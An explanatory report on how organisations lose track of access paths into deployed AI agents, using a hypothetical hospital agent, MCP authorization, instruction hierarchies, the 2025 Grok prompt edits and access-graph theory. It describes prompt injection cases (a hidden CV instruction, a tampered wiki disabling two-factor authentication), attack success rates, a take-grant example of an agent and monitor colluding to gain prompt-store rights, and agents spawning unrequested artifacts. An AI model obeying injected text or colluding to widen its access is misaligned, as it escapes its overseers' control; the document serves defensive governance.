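# Undocumented access paths into deployed AI systems and how organizations lose track of them

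## What counts as an access path into a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. A chatbot returns text to a person, while an agent can also search a records system, send an email or run a command, then use the result to choose its next action. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes how programmers were the first to use agents every day and how the same tools are now spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. To be useful in such work, an agent needs connections to the systems where the work happens.

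An access path is any route by which a person, program or document can give a deployed agent instructions, change its settings or act through it. The chat window is the obvious one, but others run through old programming interfaces, a supplier's support connection, a borrowed credential, or a document that the agent opens during a task. An organization that wants to control its agents needs a maintained inventory of the agents, their access paths, the people and programs behind each path, and the owner of each entry. An undocumented path is one that works but is missing from that inventory.

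Whether a program counts as an agent here depends on how it behaves. Canale and Soulis include any software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. This definition covers commercial assistants as well as a script of a few dozen lines written by someone in the accounts department.

### One request through a hospital agent

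A hypothetical hospital has deployed one agent for its staff. The agent answers questions about patients and procedures, changes outpatient appointments, and drafts orders for tests and medicines, which a clinician must sign. A ward nurse types a message asking it to move a patient's cardiology appointment to next week and draft orders for the blood tests requested in the patient's discharge letter from another hospital.

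The nurse is an instructor, which here means any person, program or outside party whose input the agent may act on. So is the hospital's bed-management program, which sends the agent an instruction every night to rebook the appointments of patients who are still on a ward. The program passes on what ward clerks have typed into it, so the clerks are its instructors, and a full record of instructors is a graph rather than a list.

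The chat window is a web page that sends the nurse's message to an application programming interface (API) endpoint, a network address where one program accepts requests from another. The bed-management program calls the endpoint directly, and so can anyone else who has the address and a valid key. Limits that the developers built only into the web page do not apply to direct calls.

Before the message reaches the model, the agent's software puts other text in front of it. Most of this text is the system prompt, which the developers wrote once and which opens every session. It covers whom the agent serves, what it may do, and the rule that a clinician signs each order. The software also adds configuration files and stored memory, which consists of notes the agent saves in one session and reloads in another. The nurse never sees these standing instructions, but anyone who can edit them can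 steer every later session. An account that can change the system prompt is therefore an access path, even if its holder never opens the chat window.

The software then sends the whole bundle to a model, which usually runs on somebody else's computers. According to Canale and Soulis, an agent may call the model's developer directly, use a model on a local machine, or go through a cloud platform, an aggregator that resells many companies' models, or a relay. In most agents, a single setting switches the route. A relay belongs in the inventory because it carries every prompt and reply between the agent and the model, and its operator could alter either.

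The model first outputs a tool call to fetch the discharge letter. The software retrieves the letter from the patient-records system through a connector, a link that lets an agent read from or act in another system. The letter comes back as text and joins the rest of the model's input. It was written by a physician at the other hospital whom nobody in the IT department has heard of.

The agent handles the appointment next. It reaches the scheduling system through a tool server, a program that offers agents tools and data. Tool servers usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the agent application. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server.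 A server can run on the same machine as the host or remotely, and it can offer tools (functions to call), resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made templates). The host keeps the full conversation and should pass each server only what that server needs.

A server also sends text to the model. It supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, which the model uses to pick one. It may also answer a call with a request for more input, and that request can include a passage that the host forwards to the model. If the scheduling supplier runs the server, the supplier writes some of what the hospital's model receives.

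The scheduling system accepts the change only with a credential, and the agent can hold two kinds. A delegated token, commonly issued through the OAuth standard, lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets one. The client calls the server without a token, and the server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorization server. The nurse then approves access in a browser window. The client receives an access token, which it must attach to every later request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens after the first one expires.

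The other kind of credential belongs to a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. The overnight rebooking uses one because nobody is at a screen to approve anything. The scheduling log can list a change made with the nurse's token under the nurse's name, but it lists a change made through the service account under the agent's name, regardless of who asked for it.

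Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and local servers take their credentials from the settings of the machine they run on. Permissions can also grow. When a task needs more than a token allows, the client can request a broader one, and under MCP it should combine the new permissions with those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs the protocol, attributes this to agents' tasks, which may cross several systems, run for a long time and need further privileges along the way. An inventory entry that reads "may view appointments" in January could therefore be wrong by June, even if nobody has opened a new connection.

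### Why every writable input matters

The nurse typed one message, but the model also received text from the developers, the scheduling supplier and a physician elsewhere. Conventional software can keep such inputs separate. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A programmer can fix a database command in advance and pass in the user's words separately, so the database engine never runs those words as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application, the model may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

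*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a similar fault that the telephone network once had. Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer operate the switch by whistling.

Developers of language models have tried something similar by labeling each stretch of text by source, as system prompt, user message or tool output, and training the model to give the labels different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a classifier to recognize the label from that activity. Then they applied the classifier to text whose style and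 label disagreed. Text that sounded like a user's registered mostly as a user's, even under a tool-output label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A model may therefore give a sentence in the discharge letter the authority of a staff request if it reads like one.

Models have become much harder to fool this way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims come from the developers themselves. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

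Broader tests are less reassuring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. However, the attackers could watch the whole conversation, which a stranger writing to a hospital could not. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, found that greater capability does not by itself make an agent robust.

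Even a low rate of successful attacks adds up over many attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without needing any particular victim. Anthropic therefore adds one check on the content coming into the model and another on the actions going out. A hospital with a resistant model and good checks can reasonably treat the discharge letter as a low-priority risk, but should still keep it on its list of risks.

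The letter counts as an access path even if it contains no hidden commands. The nurse asked for the blood tests that the letter requests, so even a perfect defence against hidden commands would let that list of tests through. The physician at the other hospital instructs the agent by design, and a mistaken or forged letter would produce a mistaken draft order. The useful question about any input is therefore who can write to it. David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The hospital can apply this rule only to parties it knows about.

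### Approved, recorded and working paths

Paths into an agent can be grouped into three sets: those that someone in authority approved, those listed in the inventory, and those that would carry an instruction to the agent if someone tried them now. In a well-run organization, these sets overlap a good deal. Five paths into the hospital agent show how they can differ.

| Path | Approved | Recorded | Works |
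|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window in the staff portal | yes | yes | yes |
| Endpoint for the bed-management program | yes | no | yes |
| Email address that the platform gives every agent | no | no | yes |
| Browser plugin that a radiologist installed | no | yes | yes |
| Text-message line from the pilot | yes | yes | no |

A committee approved the bed-management endpoint and recorded the decision in its minutes. A manager later compiled the inventory, starting with the list of chat users, and never read the minutes. The inventory therefore omits the endpoint, making it an undocumented access path even though it was approved.

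The company that sells the agent platform explains in its public manual that every agent also accepts instructions by email, at an address formed from the agent's name, unless the customer turns the feature off. The hospital left it on because nobody there had read that chapter. A path is therefore "undocumented" if it is missing from the organization's own current record, even if a public manual describes it.

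The radiologist's plugin is the opposite case. Nobody approved it, so it counts as shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organization's approval or knowledge. But it turned up in a routine browser check and somebody entered it in the inventory, so the hospital knows it has to decide what to do about it.

Undocumented paths are the working paths missing from the inventory, here the endpoint and the email address. Coverage is the share of working paths that the inventory records. The hospital has four working paths, and its inventory has three entries. One of those entries is the text-message line, which no longer works, so coverage is two out of four, or half. Judging an inventory by its length counts stale entries like this one and overstates coverage, in this case as three quarters.

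In a real hospital, nobody can fill in the last column just by reading documents. R is a document, and approvals can be traced through minutes, contracts and tickets, but W isn't written down anywhere. People have to find its paths by looking for them and trying them, and they may stop looking too early.

### Attack-surface management before and after agents

Security teams had this problem with websites and servers long before agents, and they developed attack-surface management, the continuous discovery of what outsiders can reach, to address it. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes trials of ten commercial products for external attack-surface management with 27 organizations. A customer typically supplies a few known domain names. The product searches public registers of web certificates and records of past address lookups for more names under those domains, resolves the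 names to network addresses, and repeats the process with what it finds. The trials found old websites that their owners believed they had shut down, a forgotten recruitment site, and new services that the security team had not heard of. The product found nearly 250 active subdomains for one charity that had only one domain and one subdomain on its list in an NCSC service.

Such scanning now finds parts of agents too. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, which sells scanning, counted 12,520 tool-server services reachable from the public internet on April 28, 2026, four days after it began collecting the data. Its probe requested a list of the tools, resources and prompts each service offered, but ran none of them. A scan like this would find the hospital's bed-management endpoint if someone had left it open to the internet, but not the discharge letter, the nurse's token or the account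 that can rewrite the system prompt, because none of those responds to requests at a public address.

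## Deciding what the inventory must record

The simplest inventory lists each agent with its supplier and responsible manager. An organization can fill in much of it from purchasing records, and the list stays short. Switching off an agent also closes every path into that agent at once. For a summarizing tool that one person runs on one laptop, with no connectors or shared files, a single line is probably enough.

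The hospital needs more than a list of agents. It has only one agent, so the list would have a single entry and the bed-management endpoint and the email address would remain unknown. If a patient's cardiology appointment disappears overnight, the manager needs to find out who could have told the agent to cancel it, and with whose credential. A list of agents would not help with that, or with working out which keys to revoke when a supplier's contract ends.

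Agents that call other agents make this harder. *The Agent Access Model*, from the network security vendor Cloudflare, describes an agent that invokes a tool, which invokes a second agent, which calls an API for the person who made the original request. The information about whom the action is for can be lost along the way. Listing each agent in the inventory would not restore it, because it concerns the connection between the agents.

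The inventory should therefore have a separate record for each access path. The list of agents is still useful as an index, because nobody can trace the paths into an agent they don't know about.

Nobody is going to keep thousands of entries current, so the hospital can group access paths. Two instructors can share an entry if they have the same powers over the agent and the hospital would cut both off by the same action. Thousands of physicians could write a discharge letter that the agent might read, but all outside physicians whose letters arrive through the records office fit in one entry. The nurse and the bed-management program need separate entries, because revoking the program's key would not affect the nurse's access.

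### The fields of an entry

An entry needs ten fields. Here they are for the hospital's overnight rebooking:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Staff agent, live version |
| Entry point | API endpoint for the bed-management program |
| Instructor | Bed-management program, and the ward clerks who type into it |
| Credential | Key to the endpoint; the agent then uses its own service account in the scheduling system |
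| What the path can change | Any outpatient appointment |
| Owner | Head of patient flow |
| Reason | Ward patients would otherwise miss their appointments |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Last use | Last night, according to the endpoint's log |
| Evidence | Committee minutes for the approval; a test call on December 1, 2026 |

"What the path can change" should describe what the credential permits, which is often more than the job requires. The rebooking job only moves appointments for patients on a ward, but the service account can move anyone's. Recording the full permission next to the reason for the path makes the excess easy to spot.

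The owner should be a named post whose holder can close the path and will hear about it if something breaks. An expiry date forces that person to decide again whether to keep the path open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, applies the same idea to individual tasks. It requires an agent's agreed scope of work to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

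A blank under "Last use" could mean that nobody has used the path or that nobody logs its use, so the entry should make clear which. As evidence, minutes show that a committee approved the path, while a dated test shows that it worked on that day. An entry with only the minutes may describe a path that no longer works, like the text-message line from the pilot.

### Ranking paths by authority

Nobody can check every path equally often. A sensible order starts with paths that can change standing instructions, because an edit there lasts until someone reverses it. Paths that can make requests in a session, like the nurse's chat window, come next, and paths that only supply content for the agent to read come last.

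This order roughly matches the one that the large developers want their models to follow. OpenAI puts its fixed "root" rules at the top, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to it in their account of the August 2026 revision.

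OpenAI reserves system messages for itself, so what the hospital calls its system prompt is a developer message in this scheme. OpenAI may add system messages that its customers cannot see. A hospital that uses an OpenAI model should therefore list OpenAI in its inventory as an instructor ranked above the hospital's own administrators.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out a looser ranking of three kinds of "principal", or party whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Anthropic comes first, then operators, who build products on its models and usually write the system prompt, then users. The ranking is not strict. Users have some protections that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. An operator can also grant users up to its own level of trust. One sentence in the hospital's system prompt could therefore give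 every user operator-level trust, so whoever maintains the inventory has to reread the prompt whenever it changes.

The most important point for an inventory is that the authority of text depends on where it enters the conversation. For example, Anthropic says Claude should treat one of Anthropic's own employees as an operator when that employee writes a system prompt. If a user's message contains text presented as coming from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. But if an intruder edits the real system prompt, the new text is in the position reserved for the operator, and the model has little to go on except whether the instruction looks reasonable. Protection therefore has to come from controlling who can edit the system prompt.

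Content that an agent reads can also gain authority. OpenAI expects a coding agent to follow the instruction files in a project when a user asks for a new feature, because the user has implicitly delegated authority to those files. In another of its examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki, where an attacker has added steps that switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask. But subtler edits may look ordinary, and for that task anyone who can edit the wiki has something close to the user's authority. A passage from a document can gain even more authority if the agent saves it to memory, where it becomes a standing instruction.

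Both rankings describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the specification, partly because training cannot cover every situation. Askell and Carlsmith, the main writers of Anthropic's constitution, acknowledge something similar about Claude. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports second-hand that a July 2026 benchmark by McCauley, Kan and Martin found that models do not reliably follow such a ranking. The hospital can therefore use the order to decide what to check first, but not what to leave out.

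A path with modest authority but a powerful credential also deserves an early check. The bed-management program, for example, can only make requests, but those requests could move every outpatient appointment in the building.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI twice lost control of who could write standing instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI had made public, found a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He took this as a sign that the system was working.

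At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI did not name the person responsible.

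Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three remedies that xAI announced. The company said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change sooner. Publication did so in February but did not prevent what happened in May. Only the extra checks could reduce the number of people able to make such a change, and their value depends on where xAI enforces them. If the system that stores the prompt still accepts unreviewed edits, the review covers only the people who choose to go through it.

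xAI has not explained which account or tool the person used in May. It may have been a path that the company had overlooked, or a well-known one that somebody misused. In either case, an inventory that listed the approved reviewers would have given the wrong answer to the question of who could rewrite Grok's prompt.

### Instructors as a graph

To answer that question for the hospital, someone has to follow access backwards from the agent. Treat every person, program, account, token and stored file as a node in a graph. Draw an edge, or arrow, from u to v if u can write what v reads as instructions or settings, or if u can act as v. The instructors of an agent a are then all the nodes with a route to it:

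I(a) = {u : a chain of one or more arrows leads from u to a}

This set includes people, accounts and files. An auditor will usually want to know who the people are, and the accounts and files show how those people get in.

The hospital's record lists three administrators who can change the system prompt. The prompt sits in a database, the prompt store, which the agent reads at the start of each session. When an engineer looks up which accounts can write to that database, there turn out to be two more ways in:

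| Way into the prompt store | People behind it | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' console | 3 administrators | yes |
| Deployment account, which installs new versions of the software | 25 developers who can trigger it | no |
| Support token | Vendor staff, number unknown | no |

The prompt store's permission list includes the deployment account but none of the developers, although each developer can make that account act. If no administrator is also a developer, at least 28 people, plus the vendor's staff, can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, but the record listed three of these people.

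The count is a minimum even before anyone asks the vendor, because whoever manages membership of the developers' group can add someone or join it, and so also has a route. The engineer should keep tracing each chain back until it ends at a person or an outside organization. The hospital then has to ask each outside organization how many of its people hold the access, and record the answer with a date.

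A route shows that someone can influence the agent, but not how much. A ward clerk can reach the agent through the bed-management program, but can only enter that a patient is on a ward, which the program turns into a fixed-form request. Each arrow therefore needs a label for what can pass along it. A search limited to routes that carry standing instructions returns the 28 people and the vendor's staff. Including routes that carry content adds every physician who can send the hospital a letter. Delegation between agents needs a different label in each direction because, under Anthropic's scheme, an agent that directs a subagent acts as its operator or user, while the subagent's reply comes back as content.

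Following routes instead of reading permission lists has a precedent in Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its Fortran compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

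In Hardy's example of a "confused deputy", a user without permission to access a billing file reached it through a compiler that had permission. The compiler had no way to tell that it shouldn't use its permission on the user's behalf. Anyone auditing the file's permissions would have found the compiler but might have stopped there. An access graph also shows the user's indirect path, with one arrow from the user to the compiler and another from the compiler to the file.

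An agent with a service account can become the same kind of deputy. A nurse who has no right to cancel a whole clinic in the scheduling system might ask the agent to do it, and the system would accept the request because the service account has permission. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, predicts that agents will make such cases more common. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user at Tymshare would have had no capability for the billing file to hand over. A delegated token gives the hospital some of this protection if the agent uses the nurse's token for the nurse's requests and never falls back on the service account. Each inventory entry therefore needs to record together who instructs the agent and which credential it uses.

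### What a search of the graph can settle

A program can find every node with a route to the agent by starting at the agent, following the arrows backwards and marking each node it meets. It examines each node and arrow at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and an ordinary computer can handle a graph with a million arrows.

Establishing who could gain a route later is harder, because people and programs can pass access on. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question with a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. The table is changed by a fixed set of commands, which check that certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects.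 For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

Harrison and colleagues used "safety" to mean the question of whether a given right can ever leak to a subject that did not already have it. For the hospital, the question might be whether a temporary contractor could ever gain the right to write to the prompt store. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system. Commands can keep creating subjects, so the table can grow without limit, and they showed that it can simulate any computer program. The right leaks exactly when the simulated program reaches its final state, and no general method can predict whether a program will do that. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper and supplied corrected proofs.

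Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result does not rule out deciding the question for a particular system or a whole class of systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they conceded that such systems are not very realistic.

The same year, *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) showed that the question can be answered quickly under a small fixed set of rules. Its model, known as take-grant, represents permissions as a graph. A subject with the "take" right over a node can copy any right the node holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create nodes and remove rights. An algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread from one node to another, even though subjects may create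 as many nodes as they like.

Even these few rules let a program gain rights from another program over which it has no rights, if the two cooperate or an attacker controls both. Suppose a monitoring program has the take right over the hospital's agent, and the agent has no rights over the monitor. The agent can create a shared vault for credentials, with take and grant rights over it. The monitor takes the grant right to the vault from the agent and uses it to put its own permission to edit the prompt store there. The agent then takes that permission from the vault. Jones and colleagues warned that informal arguments about security tend to overlook interactions of this kind.

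If an organization has a few simple rules about who may pass on access, it may well be possible to compute who could gain access in the future. But the hospital's identity system, cloud provider, agent platform and vendor each have their own rules for creating accounts and issuing tokens, and there may be no known method for computing the answer under the combined rules. The hospital can still compute who has a route today and repeat the search whenever permissions change.

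All of these methods assume the graph is already complete. In the 1976 model, the access matrix holds every permission. The hospital has no such table. The prompt store's permissions are in a database, the list of developers is in a code-hosting service, and the vendor's files list who can use the support token. Before the engineer found the deployment account, the same search would have returned three administrators, with no sign that anyone was missing.

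## How the record falls behind the system

People update an inventory when prompted by something such as a purchase, an approval request or a security review, but access to an agent can change without any of these. The hospital's inventory could be correct when the manager finishes it and wrong a week later, even if everyone has followed the rules.

### Connections that skip the approval process

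Suppose a hospital manager wants meeting notes, finds an AI note-taker online and clicks "Allow" when it asks for calendar and file access. The note-taker receives a delegated token, and anyone who can send the manager a calendar invitation can now put text in front of the note-taker. The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* points out that the person clicking rarely thinks of this as bringing in new enterprise software, and that no procurement meeting takes place. The identity system may log the new token, but nobody adds it to an inventory.

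Reco, which sells security for AI agents, told the same outlet that four in five AI tools in its telemetry operated without oversight from IT. Small and midsize companies averaged 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees. The figures don't separate agents from other AI tools.

The hospital could ask its staff what they have connected, but some would not say. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

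A supplier can also add an agent to software that the hospital approved years ago. The software already has its permissions, so no consent screen appears, and the inventory still describes an ordinary ticketing program or word processor. The record becomes wrong when the supplier releases a feature that is on by default, or when an administrator switches one on. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See* gives the examples of Salesforce's Einstein agents and Microsoft 365 Copilot, neither of which creates a new OAuth grant or appears in connection logs. Using a browser extension that it sells, Obsidian recorded nearly 70,000 events involving such features among its customers in 30 days. One busy feature can produce thousands of events, so the figure does not show how many features the customers had overlooked.

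### Access that outlives its owner or purpose

When an employee leaves, IT closes their account, but an agent they built may have its own API key or service account, which keeps working. The path is still in the inventory, so coverage does not fall, but the owner field now names somebody who can no longer close it. The same thing happens when an employee moves to another department, and IT may not hear about the move at all.

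Ofer Klein, Reco's chief executive, told The Next Web that the company commonly finds such "orphaned agents" when it first examines a customer's systems. The customer's procedure for departing staff may have worked as designed, because it covered their accounts but not the access they had delegated. Obsidian Security reports that most agents it sees across more than 50 large customers have no documented owner.

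Trials can also leave working access with no entry in the record. A team might test an agent for three months, decide against it and delete its entry, or never have made one because it was only a test, while the key still works. This is more dangerous than the case of the hospital's text-message line, whose entry remained after the line had stopped working. The record stops matching the system when the team loses interest, and no log will show when that happened.

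Organizations seem to be better at starting agents than at ending them. In the survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents said their organization clearly documented what its agents were for, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Token Security, which sells agent discovery and paid for that survey, also examined agentic chatbots in its own data. It found that 65.4% had never been used but still had active credentials, according to an article by a commercial partner in The Hacker News. A search for active agents would miss these chatbots because unused agents generate no traffic.

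### Agents without an entry of their own

An analyst at a hospital installs an AI agent on a laptop and runs it under the analyst's own login. The agent reads patient records with the analyst's permissions, and the records system logs its activity under the analyst's name. The agent is part of the hospital's systems from its first action, but a review of accounts would find only an authorized employee. If the agent had used a delegated token, the authorization server would have a record of which program received it. Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for such agents on the machines themselves.

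AI agents fairly commonly run under human identities or shared accounts, to judge by the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which reports a January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 31% said their organization let agents operate under human identities, and 43% said agents relied on shared service accounts, where a single account can hide several agents. Sixty-eight percent said their organization could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions.

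Agents also create software. For example, an analyst asks an agent to combine two reports every morning. The agent writes a script, schedules it and sets up a tool server to query the database. The analyst sees the combined report and may never learn that the server exists. Canale and Soulis call software like this "second-order" shadow IT. The first order is the unapproved tool that the employee uses. Some of these programs call a model and can create further scripts, which are a third order. The inventory falls behind each time an agent leaves one of these programs running.

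There is good evidence that agents help to write tool servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined the repositories of 19,388 public MCP servers for traces of AI help, such as a change that lists a coding agent as co-author. The share of new servers with such a trace in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, since not every agent leaves a trace. But a person may have requested and checked every one of these servers, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents create on their own initiative.

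### A model of compounding growth

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to ask what happens if unapproved tools start creating more unapproved tools. They begin with ordinary shadow IT, where people have to find and adopt each tool themselves. In month t, A(t) employees each adopt κ new tools, and a share δ of the existing tools disappears. The stock S(t) follows

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + κA(t)

Once all N employees have become users, the stock levels off at S = κN/δ, where monthly losses, δS, equal monthly additions, κN.

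For agents, the equation becomes

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X(t) | Unapproved artifacts in month t: scripts, automations, tool servers and the like |
| A(t) | Employees who use an unapproved agent in month t |
| ρ | Artifacts that each of these employees creates per month, assumed to be far more than κ |
| δ | Share of artifacts that disappears each month, through removal or abandonment |
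| φ | Share of artifacts that are agentic, meaning they can create others without a person |
| σ | Artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month |

Every month, the existing stock is multiplied by g = 1 − δ + σφ, and the employees add ρA(t). If σφ is smaller than δ, g is below 1 and the stock levels off. Setting X(t+1) = X(t), with all N employees as users, gives X = ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, g is above 1 and the stock grows exponentially, even if the employees stop creating anything.

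An agentic artifact lasts 1/δ months on average and creates σφ new agentic artifacts a month, so it creates an average of σφ/δ of them over its lifetime. When this number is above the threshold of one, the population grows without further human help.

In their illustration, Canale and Soulis set ρ at 0.5 and σφ at 0.10. This σφ would fit, for example, an organization where a fifth of the artifacts are agentic and each of those creates a new artifact every two months. They compare retirement rates of 0.05 and 0.15. The table adds two rates in between and assumes that every employee uses an unapproved agent.

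| δ | Successors per agentic artifact | Artifacts per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Long-run growth of 5% a month, doubling in about 14 months |
| 0.10 | 1 | Growth of 0.5 every month |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | Settles at 50 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | Settles at 10 |

The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.05, or 14.2 months. The level of 10 comes from 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) and is still ten times the level in the version without agents. Faster removal can stop the runaway growth, but bringing the stock back down would also require fewer new artifacts. Near the threshold, a small change in δ has a very large effect.

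An inventory goes out of date even when the stock is stable. Suppose the hospital lists every artifact on January 1 and then adds nothing to the list for a year. With δ at 0.15 and the stock steady at 10 per employee, only 0.85¹², or 14%, of the listed artifacts survive and new ones replace the rest, so the list covers 14% of what exists. With δ at 0.05, more of the listed artifacts survive, but the total grows so much that the list covers at most 30%. In both cases the hospital has to keep searching for new artifacts.

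Nobody knows whether any organization is near the threshold, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any is above it today. They know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others without a person involved. Stein's figures don't provide one, because a server that a developer asked an agent to write counts towards ρ.

They also note that exponential growth follows from the form of the equation once g exceeds 1. A real organization would run into limits on staff attention, computing budgets and useful work for the artifacts to do. Evidence for the wider trends that make rapid growth plausible comes mainly from analysts' forecasts and vendors' surveys, and the forecasts mostly concern approved software. Adoption is also uneven and changing quickly.

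Another weakness of the model is that it counts an abandoned artifact as gone, even though an abandoned trial with a working key is still an access path. For the inventory, δ is therefore lower than the rate at which people stop using artifacts. An organization could estimate ρ and δ by searching for artifacts twice, a few months apart, and checking which were new and which had stopped working. To estimate σ, it would also have to find out whether a person had asked for each new one.

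### What people report about visibility

Organizations keep finding agents they did not know about, which is the best-known symptom of drift. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security financed the survey and helped write it. Although 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by cloud software with built-in automation and developer-created workflows (40% each).

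If the 68% who reported high visibility and the 82% who found unknown agents are both shares of all respondents, at least half of respondents gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) explains that a team can see enough to run its agents from day to day without being sure that it has found them all. Timing may also matter, because a team that found an agent in March and then improved its records could truthfully report high visibility the following January. Teams that search well will also find more agents, while a company that never looked would have nothing to report and would be counted among the remaining 18%.

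The 82% figure can't be used to estimate coverage, because a respondent who found one forgotten script among a thousand known agents counts the same as one who found five hundred. The press release's headline says 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but the respondents reported agents they had already found.

It is also unclear what counted as unknown. The alliance describes agents or workflows that security or IT had not known about. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), an article for Token Security, describes ones created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. A committee approved the hospital's bed-management endpoint but nobody put it in the inventory, so it could fit the first description but not the second.

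The respondents were volunteers. The apparent invitation to this survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, offered gift cards and a prize draw for answering about 29 questions in five minutes. That leaves about ten seconds per question, too little time to check a record. The invitation also named shadow agents as a topic, which may have attracted people who had found some. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

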